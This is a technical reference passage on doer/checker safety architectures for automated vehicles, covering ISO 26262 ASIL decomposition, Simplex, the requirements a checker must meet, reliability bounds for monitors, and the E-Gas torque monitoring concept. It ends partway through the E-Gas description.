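# Doer/Checker Architectures and the Burden They Put on the Checker

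## The doer/checker pattern and the integrity levels it redistributes

A doer/checker architecture divides a safety-critical control task between two components. The doer, usually the larger and more complicated one, works out what the vehicle should do and issues a command or a planned path. The checker examines that output before it reaches the brakes, steering or engine. If the output is unsafe, the checker blocks it and commands something safe instead. The pattern is also called "commander/monitor" (Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*) and "monitor/actuator" (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020, *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*).

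The pattern is appealing because developers do not have to prove the doer safe if the checker catches every unsafe output. They can then build the doer by ordinary commercial methods or train it from data. The checker must supply whatever assurance the doer lacks. The main open question about the pattern is whether the checker can do this and remain simple enough to trust.

Take a car whose path comes from a learned planner, a neural network that turns sensor data into a path for the next few seconds. Beside it runs a checker with a single rule, the distance the car needs in order to stop:

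d = vρ + v²/(2b)

Here v is the speed, ρ the delay before the brakes take hold, and b the deceleration they achieve. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the car covers 10 metres before it starts to slow and 40 metres while slowing, so d is 50 metres. When a proposed path would leave less than d between the car and the nearest obstacle ahead, the checker discards the path and brakes. This checker defines a gap shorter than d as unsafe, its safe action is braking, and the intended safe state is a standstill. Other checkers define unsafe differently. In the design that Mehmed and colleagues describe, the checker's side of the system computes the free space around the car from its own sensor processing, and a path passes only if it lies entirely inside that space.

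A checker can accept an unsafe path (a miss) or reject a safe one (a false intervention). Mehmed and colleagues point out that false interventions can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes suddenly in ordinary traffic may be hit from behind by a driver who had no reason to expect it. They attribute some of these errors to the checker's coarser picture of the world, in which the outline of an obstacle extends over road that is actually free. A checker's permissiveness is the share of truly safe behaviour that it lets through. Suppose the engineers of the example car, worried about rain, set b to 3 m/s² for all weathers. The required distance rises to about 77 metres, so on a dry road the checker now rejects every path that leaves between 50 and 77 metres, although the car could have stopped.

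### Why developers want a checker

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), is the international standard that covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements from a safety goal for the vehicle, then allocate them step by step to the architecture and finally to individual pieces of hardware and software. An assessor should be able to trace the chain from the goal down to a software unit and its tests, and back.

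A trained network breaks the chain because its behaviour resides in a great many numerical weights, and no identifiable group of them implements the requirement to keep a stopping distance. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning in the car industry, found it evident that some of the standard's process requirements cannot apply to machine-learned software units. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives part of the reason, observing that engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because nobody has a succinct statement of which output belongs to which input. Without such a statement, a verifier has nothing to verify the network against.

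Road testing could get round the problem because it requires no view of the network's inside, but it takes a great many miles. If a fleet's true rate of fatal crashes is r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn reaches 3. The fleet must therefore cover about three times the average human distance between fatal crashes, with no fatal crash of its own, before its makers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it does better than human drivers. Jackson and colleagues put this at 275 million miles, against a human rate of roughly one fatality per 100 million. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had at that time reported 20 million. A bigger fleet would get there sooner, but they also note that a change to the code invalidates the statistics, however many cars there are, because the miles are evidence about the software that was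 driving.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of systems in which one network does most of the processing from sensor input to planned path, found that most published work offers better benchmark scores rather than formal guarantees. It concluded that a practical system will probably need mechanisms that monitor or constrain the network while the car drives. Koopman and Wagner had proposed this ten years earlier in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), which recommended a monitor/actuator pair to separate the most complex autonomy functions from simpler safety functions. They thought the autonomy algorithms themselves would be hard to certify, but that the system could feasibly be arranged so that existing software safety methods would suffice.

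Cost is another reason to use the pattern. Components with higher integrity ratings cost more to develop, as Fu and colleagues note, so a commercially viable system has as few of them as possible.

### ASIL and QM

The ratings, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), run from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). To assign one, an analyst takes a hazardous event and estimates how badly it could injure people (severity, S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where it could occur (exposure, E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for those involved to avert the harm (controllability, C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) includes the standard's table for combining these estimates, which is equivalent to adding the three digits. A sum of 10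 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM ("quality management"), which means that the maker's normal quality process suffices and the standard requires no special safety development.

In the running example, the planner might steer the car into a stationary truck at 72 km/h. Survival is uncertain (S3), the car spends much of its time on roads with other vehicles (E4), and there is no driver to intervene (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the hazard is ASIL D. If an attentive driver could normally brake in time, controllability would drop to C2 and the hazard to ASIL C. Abbaspour and colleagues expect automation to push some systems towards higher ASILs for this reason.

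*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that an ASIL stands for a degree of rigour in development, including which testing techniques and documents the developer needs. It is not a measured failure rate. The standard's tables grade individual methods by level. Among the architectural mechanisms for handling software errors, for instance, the standard highly recommends only graceful degradation at ASIL C, but both graceful degradation and independent parallel redundancy at ASIL D.

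A function rated QM can still be dangerous, though the rating is easily misread as "harmless". Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. They then analysed the same feature under ISO 21448, a companion standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, when the system performs too poorly for the situation, and found a hazard of severity S2 and controllability C2. In that hazard, the perception software wrongly classifies the road as suitable, the feature engages, and the driver lets go while the road still requires steering. The caution applies even more to a doer, because a planner behind a checker may carry a QM rating although its errors could kill, and the only justification for the rating is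 that another component is there to stop those errors.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

The rule that allows such a rating is ASIL decomposition, in Part 9 of the standard. For the example car it goes as follows. The safety goal is that the car must not drive into an obstacle ahead, and the goal carries ASIL D. Every requirement that engineers derive from the goal inherits the D, so a planner working alone would be an ASIL D component. The designer now adds a checker and places the requirement on both components. Since either one should prevent the collision, ISO permits lower ratings, but only in certain combinations. When the pair consists of a function and the safety mechanism that guards it, the mechanism should take the higher rating of the two. For an ASIL D requirement that leaves these options:

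| Permitted split | Planner (the function) | Checker (the safety mechanism) |
|---|---|---|
| C(D) + A(D) | ASIL A(D) | ASIL C(D) |
| B(D) + B(D) | ASIL B(D) | ASIL B(D) |
| D(D) + QM(D) | QM(D) | ASIL D(D) |

The letter in parentheses gives the rating of the original goal. An element marked A(D) follows the process for ASIL A but serves an ASIL D goal, and its lower rating depends on a partner element.

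Only the split into D(D) and QM(D) is of much use for a learned planner. A planner at A(D) or B(D) would still have to go through an ISO 26262 safety process, which a trained network cannot readily do. With QM(D), ordinary quality management can be enough, though ISO 26262 still places a safety requirement on the function, to be met with the rigour of its new rating.

Any split must meet two conditions. First, each of the two requirements must satisfy the original one by itself, so the checker has to prevent the collision even when the planner's output is as bad as it could be. Second, the two components must be sufficiently independent. Duplicated software generally fails this test because both copies contain the same mistakes. Without sufficient independence, both requirements go back to the original ASIL, as Sari and Reuss (2019) also stress in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous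 Driving Systems*.

This condition is hard to meet in an automated car. Suppose the planner and the checker both take their list of obstacles from one camera network, and the network misses the truck. The planner proposes to drive on, and the checker finds more than 50 metres of apparently empty road and approves the path. Because one fault can defeat both components, the planner can no longer be rated QM and must meet ASIL D again. Sari and Reuss therefore apply decomposition to the whole chain, from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) through perception to the decision algorithms. They also extend the analysis of common failures to cover shortcomings of the technology as well as breakdowns. Mehmed and colleagues address the same problem by dividing their system into the doer, the checker's own perception and the comparison block, and assuming that each fails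 independently. They expect the comparison block to be an ASIL D component.

These clauses are from the 2011 edition, which covered passenger cars up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), widened the scope to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO marked it for revision in July 2024.

### Where the requirement goes

The split into D(D) and QM(D) still leaves one ASIL D component, now the checker instead of the planner, and adds some obligations. Decomposition does not generally apply to the element that switches between two channels, so whatever selects between the planner's path and the braking command keeps the full rating. The requirements on random hardware failures do not change. The split also requires evidence that the planner and checker are independent. If switching off the planner does not prevent the harm, as when the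 car is at motorway speed, ISO requires proof that the remaining elements will be available when needed. Some designs therefore add a separate fallback controller to bring the car to a stop.

A designer may split the checker's requirement again, since the standard allows repeated decomposition. For example, the checker's D(D) could become B(D) and B(D). The designer would then need two independent checkers, each able to satisfy the original requirement alone. Each would be somewhat less demanding than the single D(D) checker, but the designer would also have to prove that the two are independent of each other.

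The pattern therefore moves the integrity requirement to the checker without lowering it, but may reduce the amount of software that has to meet it. Jackson and colleagues use the term "trusted base" for the parts of a system on which its safety properties depend; anything outside the trusted base can fail without making the system unsafe. Their figures show why its size matters. NASA's flight software has cost over $1,000 per line, while conventional software might cost $10 to $50. The seL4 project, which proved an operating-system kernel correct, needed about 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines of code. A manufacturer could conceivably spend that on a small checker, but the cost would be prohibitive for a complete driving system, and it is doubtful that any sum would be enough for the learned parts.

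The saving therefore depends on the checker being the easier component to build. In a note to the rule that gives the safety mechanism the higher rating, ISO observes that such mechanisms generally have "lower complexity and lower size than the intended functionality", but it does not require this. A designer whose checker grows as complicated as the planner can still comply with the rule, but gains nothing by doing so and must develop a complicated component to ASIL D.

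### Command/monitor pairs, Simplex and the Boeing 777

The pattern came to cars from aviation. In a command/monitor pair, one computer drives the control surface or engine while a second monitors it and cuts off its output when something is wrong. Engineers call such a pair fail-silent because, when faulty, it produces no command instead of a wrong one. The two computers can be equally well built and monitor each other. Having a more trustworthy component supervise a less trustworthy one is a further step.

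Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives an example from aviation, which has its own scale for software, with Level A for the most critical. The autopilot is certified to Level A. The flight guidance system, which sends commands to the autopilot, is too complex for Level A and reaches only Level C, but the flight control system as a whole must still meet Level A. Designers had solved such problems case by case. Sha wanted a general method, and had published its principle in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity".

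Sha illustrates the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items in the list, but a small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any. When it finishes, a check runs once through the list to see whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does. The arrangement is useful because checking that a list is in order takes far less work than sorting it.

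Vehicle commands are harder to check than lists, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering or braking command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture instead checks whether the system could recover. The system may execute a doubtful command as long as a simple, reliable controller could still take over from the resulting state. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the designer first defines a safe region, the set of states that are within the system's operating limits and exclude outcomes such as collisions. Inside it is a smaller recovery region, the set of states from which the high-assurance controller can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The boundary of the recovery region is the switching condition.

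The example car shows why the smaller region is necessary. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the truck, the car has not hit anything, but it needs 50 metres to stop, so switching then is too late. The checker has to act while the gap still exceeds the stopping distance, and it has to evaluate the state that the next command would produce. Suppose the gap is 53 metres and the planner issues a command every tenth of a second. If the planner proposes holding speed, the gap after one step will be 51 metres and the stopping distance 50, so the checker accepts. If the planner proposes accelerating at 3 m/s², the gap will be just under 51 metres, but the car will be slightly faster and need about 51.4 metres to stop. The checker therefore rejects the command and brakes while there is still room to stop.

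*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) applies Simplex to a car that follows another. An advanced controller drives, and a baseline controller brakes. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when the gap is about to fall below a safe following distance, and switches back once the gap is comfortably restored. The safety proof requires models of the baseline controller, the switching rule and the cars' motion, but no knowledge of the advanced controller's internals. The advanced controller can therefore be a black box, which makes Simplex attractive for learned planners.

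The best-known example in service is the Boeing 777. According to Sha, its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft to optimise flight over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had by then been in use for more than 25 years and were thoroughly understood by engineers. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope in which the secondary controller could keep it stable. This is a good example of a recovery region but a weaker example of a low-integrity doer, since Sha calls the normal controller complex and does not suggest that Boeing developed it to a lower standard.

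The comparison with cars has a more serious limit. Simplex assumes that the controller is the hardest part to get right, but Jackson and colleagues argue that in an automated car the hardest part is perception. An aircraft's stability depends largely on quantities such as airspeed and attitude, which its instruments measure. The example car's checker can compute the stopping distance with one line of arithmetic, but the 53-metre distance to the truck comes from software that must first detect the truck. In a standard Simplex design, that software sits outside the safety controller, which relies on its output without checking it. The software is therefore part of the trusted base, and in most automated cars it contains large neural networks that no one has verified.

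## What the checker must satisfy for a low-integrity doer to be acceptable

Under ASIL decomposition, a planner may carry a QM rating only if the checker can prevent the harm by itself, whatever path the planner proposes. For it to do so, its definition of unsafe must cover every output that could cause the harm, and its safe action must work from any state in which the checker may have to use it. Its developers must also build it to the integrity level that the planner would otherwise have to meet.

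### A complete definition of unsafe

The example car's checker only compares the gap ahead with the stopping distance. Suppose the planner proposes to take a bend with a radius of 40 metres at 20 m/s on an empty road. The checker finds no obstacle and accepts the plan. But following the bend requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r, or 10 m/s², and the tyres can supply only about 8.8 m/s² on dry asphalt (a friction coefficient of 0.9). The car leaves the road even though the checker worked as designed.

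Stahl, Eicher and colleagues (2020), in *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*, make the same point about checkers that look only for collisions. Their own checker, the Supervisor, is an ASIL D component that guards the unrated planner of an autonomous racing car. To decide what it should check, they divided the car's surroundings into subsystems, such as the road, fixed objects and other traffic, and listed every interface between these and the car. For each interface they asked what kind of fault could endanger the car. This produced six criteria for a safe path:

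- The software has recognised every object in the scene correctly.
- The car does not cause contact with any object or road user.
- The path matches the car's actual position.
- The path stays within the friction limits.
- The car is physically able to follow the path, given its turning circle, engine and brakes.
- The path obeys the traffic or race rules.

The Supervisor rejects any path that breaks one of these, so it would have caught the bend. But Stahl and colleagues say their method cannot guarantee a complete list, and they rely on later testing to keep the probability of undiscovered gaps low.

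A definition limited to forward collisions omits many hazards. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites a US government study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. It also reports tests by the American Automobile Association in which current automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at intersections. Even a checker that covered all 37 categories might be incomplete, because an automated car can fail in ways that people do not. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews, and a checker that looks only for collisions would not catch a robotaxi blocking a fire engine.

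Bloomfield and Rushby also give the opposite view, that perhaps the checker need not know which of many circumstances led to the danger, because at the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. That would make the definition much shorter, but only for collisions, and engineers would still have to show that the checker always selects the right response.

### A safe action that works wherever the checker may need it

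Suppose rain has reduced the example car's maximum braking to 3 m/s², while its checker still assumes 5 m/s². At 50 metres from the truck, the checker rejects the planner's path, as its rule requires, and brakes. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes take hold, slows over the remaining 40, and hits the truck at about 45 km/h.

A state is therefore safe only if the safe action would succeed from it, on the actual road surface and with the actual brakes. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) points out that Simplex designs assume engineers can work out the whole recovery region in advance, and it relaxes this "closed world assumption" in its own design. The assumption is easier to defend for an aircraft with decades of flight data than for a car, where the region changes with the weather and the surrounding traffic.

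Stahl and colleagues avoid computing the region in advance. Their method requires the software to generate two paths in every cycle, one for driving on and an emergency path that ends at a standstill. The Supervisor checks both. If it rejects either, the car follows the emergency path approved in the previous cycle. A car that sets off with an approved emergency path will therefore always have one, because each cycle either replaces it with a newly approved path or has the car follow it. The unrated planner can generate the emergency paths, because the car follows only those the Supervisor has approved. But an approved path will not help if the Supervisor relied on a wrong assumption, such as too high an estimate of friction on an icy road.

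Stopping is not always safe either. A nuclear reactor's protection system can order a shutdown whenever it detects danger, but a car that stops on a level crossing may face a worse hazard than the one it stopped for. Bloomfield and Rushby do not find emergency braking attractive as the only response to danger.

### High-integrity development

The third condition concerns mistakes in the checker itself. If a programmer enters 8 m/s² instead of 5 for the braking deceleration, the example car's checker requires 35 metres instead of 50, and no other component will detect the error. Stahl and colleagues require the Supervisor to behave simply and predictably enough to be verified, produce results in real time, be separate from the rest of the system, and have integrity in both hardware and software. They also place it in series between the planner and the controller, with no route around it, so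 that no planned path can reach the wheels unchecked.

The Supervisor gets the positions of other vehicles and the friction limit from outside sources and assumes they are correct. In the racing application, Stahl and colleagues could assume correct positions because the vehicles received them by radio. On an ordinary road, most of this information would come from perception software, which would then need the same integrity as the Supervisor. Jackson and colleagues doubt that a conventional monitor in an autonomous car can have all the properties it needs.

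### Assuming that the doer is malicious

Engineers can wrongly believe that a design meets these conditions because they picture the failures they expect. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) collected reasoning errors they had found in numerous safety cases, mainly for autonomous ground vehicles. An excerpt, *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (2019), describes a thought experiment in which the doer knows the full design and tries to cause harm in the worst way possible. This doer includes all software, sensors and actuators that the designers have classed as not safety-related. If it could succeed, it is safety-relevant, and its developers must build it to a sufficiently high integrity level. Anyone who argues that such an outcome is unlikely in practice needs strong evidence.

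Treating the planner as malicious avoids having to predict how it will fail, and such predictions are unreliable for a learned planner. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective, and that further training could make the vehicle less safe overall while making the controller's own behaviour safer. A checker's record against one version of a planner is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against the next version.

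A common way to fail the test is to let the doer override the checker. Suppose the example car keeps braking for plastic bags, so its engineers add a message that lets the planner declare an obstacle harmless. A malicious planner would declare the truck harmless, and a faulty one could too, so the planner must meet ASIL D again.

A design can also contain a less obvious override. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an incident on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps. Both had known faults, and the one the system judged healthier could not transmit its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning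 computer disregarded it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since the control computers had more sensor data. As a result, a control computer could block the independent warning merely by appearing healthy. The investigators recommended that the warning always get through.

Another mistake is to let the checker cover only some of the hazards. If the example checker monitors only the gap ahead, a malicious planner can still cause a crash at the bend or swerve into a car alongside. The planner is the only protection against these hazards. Koopman and colleagues add that the designers are then also trusting the doer's requirements, which may be wrong.

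In some designs, the safety layer monitors only the doer's heartbeat, a regular signal that shows the doer is running, and its self-test, without examining its output. The safety layer takes over if the heartbeat stops or the self-test reports a fault. This works only if a broken doer triggers one of these conditions. Koopman and colleagues point out that a timer in the doer's computer can keep sending the heartbeat after much of the driving software has crashed or begun to produce wrong results. A fault can also disable the self-test. Even a working self-test shows at best that the doer is operating as designed, and nobody has verified that the design is safe. For instance, a test might confirm that a learned planner's weights are intact even though those weights will steer the car into a truck.

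Shared perception fails the test for a similar reason, since a malicious doer that supplies the checker's list of obstacles can leave the truck out. Bloomfield and Rushby recount how perception failed in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The sensors first detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and never established where the victim was heading. A checker that relied on the same tracking could not have compared the car's path with a predicted path for the victim.

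### How small the remaining failures must be

A calculation gives some idea of how demanding the three conditions are. The formula and the values in it are this reference's own illustration, not a published model:

Harm rate = λ[u + (1 − u)(m + (1 − m)s)] + f·h

- λ is the rate at which the doer produces unsafe outputs.
- u is the share of these that fall outside the definition of unsafe.
- m is the share of the rest that the checker misses.
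- s is the chance that the safe action fails after a correct rejection.
- f is the rate of false interventions.
- h is the average harm per false intervention.

The bracket accounts for what can happen to one unsafe output. With probability u, the definition does not cover the output, and it goes through. Otherwise, the checker may miss it, with probability m, or reject it but fail to bring the car to safety, with probability s. The formula pessimistically counts every unsafe output that gets through as a harmful event.

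This example assumes one unsafe output in a thousand hours (λ = 10⁻³ per hour) and a target of 10⁻⁸ harmful events per hour. The human rate is roughly one fatality per 100 million miles, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at the average speed of 30 mph that Bloomfield and Rushby assume. The target is therefore about thirty times stricter than human performance. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it plausible that the public will expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the country's road deaths, would be a disaster.

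Even without false interventions, the bracket must not exceed 10⁻⁵. For small values it nearly equals u + m + s, so their sum must not exceed about 10⁻⁵. If each is 3 × 10⁻⁶, unsafe outputs cause 9 × 10⁻⁹ harmful events per hour, and false interventions may cause at most 10⁻⁹ more. If one false intervention in a thousand causes harm, the checker may brake unnecessarily at most once in a million hours.

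Because the terms add, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. If the definition omits 1 per cent of the planner's unsafe outputs, the harm rate is at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times the target, even if the checker never misses and the brakes never fail. A malicious doer would choose all its unsafe outputs from those the definition omits, so u would be 1 and the checker would prevent no harm.

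The formula also shows how the result Terrosi and colleagues observed can occur. Suppose u and s are zero, and further training halves λ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ but leaves mostly unusual errors, so that m rises from 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. The planner now makes half as many errors, but the harm rate has doubled to 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Testing cannot easily establish values this small. Stahl and colleagues replayed 32 artificial critical scenarios to the Supervisor, which classified all of them acceptably by criteria they admit were liberal. If those scenarios had been a random sample of a planner's unsafe outputs, 32 successes would show with 95 per cent confidence only that m is below about 9 per cent. Showing that m is below 3 × 10⁻⁶ would take about a million unsafe outputs without a miss. A planner that produces one every thousand hours would take a billion hours to produce that many. Engineers can collect them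 faster by injecting artificial faults, but the sample then reflects the failures they thought of.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what an assessor can conclude from a checker's driving logs. False interventions are hard to count because braking changes what happens next. A safe outcome after braking does not prove that the braking was necessary, so the assessor has to simulate what would have happened without it.

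They also calculate how much error-free operation would restore an assessor's 95 per cent confidence in a checker after a single error. They use the most sceptical prior beliefs the evidence allows. If the checker had made about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions before the error, it would need about 10¹³ more. At ten decisions a second, that is over 30,000 years of driving. If the log records the error but not whether it was a miss or a false intervention, the same method gives a figure about a thousand times smaller, which is dangerously optimistic. With weaker prior evidence about each type of error, no amount of further driving would be enough.

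### Why an ASIL does not supply the number

The checker's ASIL sets how rigorously it must be developed, so m cannot be taken from that rating. An ASIL D rating does not show, for example, that the software misses only one unsafe output in a million. Salako and Muhammad, whose example is a monitor that contributes to an ASIL D goal, say they did not derive their reliability targets from the rating.

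Hardware parts fail at random, and engineers can estimate the rate from large numbers of identical parts. Software fails when an input exposes a mistake, and every copy contains the same mistake. Its failure rate depends on which mistakes remain and how often the inputs that expose them occur on the road. Littlewood and Rushby accept that some development methods can eliminate whole classes of fault, but they point out that engineers usually know very little about how much a method improves reliability on average, and generally nothing about how much it improves the reliability of a particular system.

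Bloomfield and Rushby associate the lower levels of established standards for aircraft and industrial software with failure rates of roughly 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, but call such allocations speculative. Littlewood and Rushby note that software developed to the higher aviation levels is used in functions that must fail no more than about once in 10⁹ hours, and that its record in service has supported this use. They interpret this as evidence that rigorous development makes it probable that the software contains no critical fault at all. An assessor can use that probability in a calculation.

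### The "possibly perfect" channel

Their analysis grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its target was no more than one failure per thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

An assessor cannot just multiply the failure probabilities of two complex channels. Some situations are harder than others, so if one channel fails, the situation is probably a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail too. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands therefore fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁶ plus a covariance term, which measures how far the same situations are difficult for both and which assessors can rarely estimate.

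It drops out if one channel is so simple that it may be free of critical faults. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the chance that A fails when it meets a demand picked at random, and pB the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. Littlewood and Rushby then argue as follows:

1. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
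2. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's imperfection is a fact about its whole design and does not vary from one demand to the next. Knowing it gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

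The third step treats pA and pB as known. Real assessors have only beliefs about them, and the beliefs may be linked. If A fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, later returned to this difficulty. Littlewood and Rushby handle it by setting aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, and by assuming that the system always fails if such a fault exists:

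P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are now the assessor's estimates for the case without common faults. With C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ reduces PA × PB to 10⁻⁸, but the bound remains just above 10⁻⁵ because of C. In a car, C would cover faults in a shared camera network and a shared misunderstanding of what is dangerous.

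A planner drives continuously instead of waiting for a demand, so Littlewood and Rushby derive a second bound for a working channel with a monitor:

Failure rate ≤ M + FA × PB

FA is the failure rate of the working channel, PB is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, and M is the rate of failures caused by mechanisms that the two share. They regard values of PB between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ as credible. If the illustrative planner is the working channel, with FA = 10⁻³ per hour, then FA × PB is 10⁻⁷ per hour even at the best of these values, ten times the target. The planner's own failure rate would have to fall to 10⁻⁴ per hour, and its makers would have to demonstrate this by testing. The bound thus takes account of a doer's proven reliability, which the malicious-doer test does not, but it is little help to a designer who hopes to need no evidence about the doer.

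The bound strongly favours a simple checker. Nobody could credibly claim that a checker with 100,000 lines of code is perfect, and without that claim the third step fails and the covariance must be included again. If the checker is very small, engineers can try to prove formally that it is correct, or use tools that generate it from a formal statement of the property.

But "perfect" means only that the checker correctly tests the property its designers chose. On American Airlines Flight 903, in May 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 checked for faulty data on a data bus. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign that the bus had failed. The aircraft was stalling, and the roll rates were real. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. It had worked as specified, so a proof of its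 correctness would have changed nothing. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding near-certain perfection from a monitor whose property is a poor indicator of the danger. In the harm-rate formula, PB limits m and has no effect on u.

The episode also shows why false interventions need separate attention. A second channel can compensate if the monitor fails to intervene when it should, but only the monitor itself can prevent a false alarm. Where false alarms have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby would require the monitor's probability of imperfection with respect to them to be about 10⁻⁶. They would accept a higher probability if tests showed that even an imperfect monitor seldom raises false alarms.

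### Simplicity against permissiveness

A simple checker tends to reject more safe paths. Calculating the exact boundary between safe and unsafe takes a lot of computation, so a simple checker uses a cruder boundary that lies well inside the safe region. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a checker that keeps a large buffer around obstacles. The vehicle then has to take longer routes, and it may be unable to enter an alley only slightly wider than itself.

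Suppose the car is 1.9 metres wide and the alley 2.4 metres, which leaves 25 centimetres on each side. A checker that requires 50 centimetres rejects every path through. Its engineers could let the buffer shrink at walking pace, but the checker would then need to measure the car's position and heading to within a few centimetres, allow for the mirrors, and distinguish a wall from a person who might step forward. They would have to develop each addition to ASIL D. An override is appealing because it would get the car through with far less work. Koopman and colleagues regard the trade-off as inherent and want designers to accept it openly.

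Stahl and colleagues point out that a checker allowing for every possible manoeuvre by other vehicles would never let the car overtake. They instead assumed limits on how hard other vehicles brake and accelerate, which makes the checker more permissive but leaves it wrong if a vehicle exceeds those limits.

Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the trade-off also affects the planner, which may have to give up a safe and efficient manoeuvre because it would set off the emergency system. In one example, the planner identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the simple checker registers an unknown obstruction and brakes hard. They suggest adding a more capable safety layer between the planner and the checker, which might itself use machine learning and would change lanes early as a precaution. The safety claim would still rest on the simple checker, and the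 extra layer would only make its interventions rarer.

Bloomfield and Rushby also propose several simple checkers, each for a narrow range of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while cameras with speed control would look further ahead on a motorway. Each checker could be more permissive in its own conditions without becoming more complicated. However, the component that recognises the conditions and selects the checker would become part of the trusted base, because a wrong selection applies the wrong rule. They think this component could conceivably work without machine learning. For checkers in general, they remain torn between conventional designs, which engineers could assure but which may intervene too crudely to be acceptable, and designs with learned perception, which may behave acceptably but which nobody can yet assure.

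## Torque limiters in engine control and in openpilot

Some checkers compare a few quantities that the car already measures, such as pedal position and motor torque, with numerical limits. They need no perception because they never examine the road. German carmakers have long used one such checker to supervise electronic throttles, and the American company comma.ai uses another to supervise a neural network that steers.

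### The E-Gas monitoring concept

In a car with an electronic throttle, sensors measure the accelerator pedal's position, and software in the engine control unit sets how far the throttle opens. A mistake in that software could make the car accelerate when the driver does not want it to. A working group of Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and Volkswagen published a common defence, the *Standardized E-Gas Monitoring Concept for Gasoline and Diesel Engine Control Units*, which divides the control unit into three levels.

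Level 1 is the doer. It turns the pedal position into a torque request and sets the throttle, fuel injection and ignition to match, while also managing emissions, idle speed and smoothness. Level 2 is the checker, a separate set of routines on the same processor. It works as follows:

1. From the pedal position, the engine speed and any request from a system such as cruise control, it calculates the highest torque that the engine may produce at that moment (the permissible torque).
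2. From measurements such as air flow and ignition timing, or injection time in a diesel, it estimates the torque that the engine is actually producing.
3. If the actual torque exceeds the permissible torque by more than a set margin for more than a set time, it triggers the safe action.

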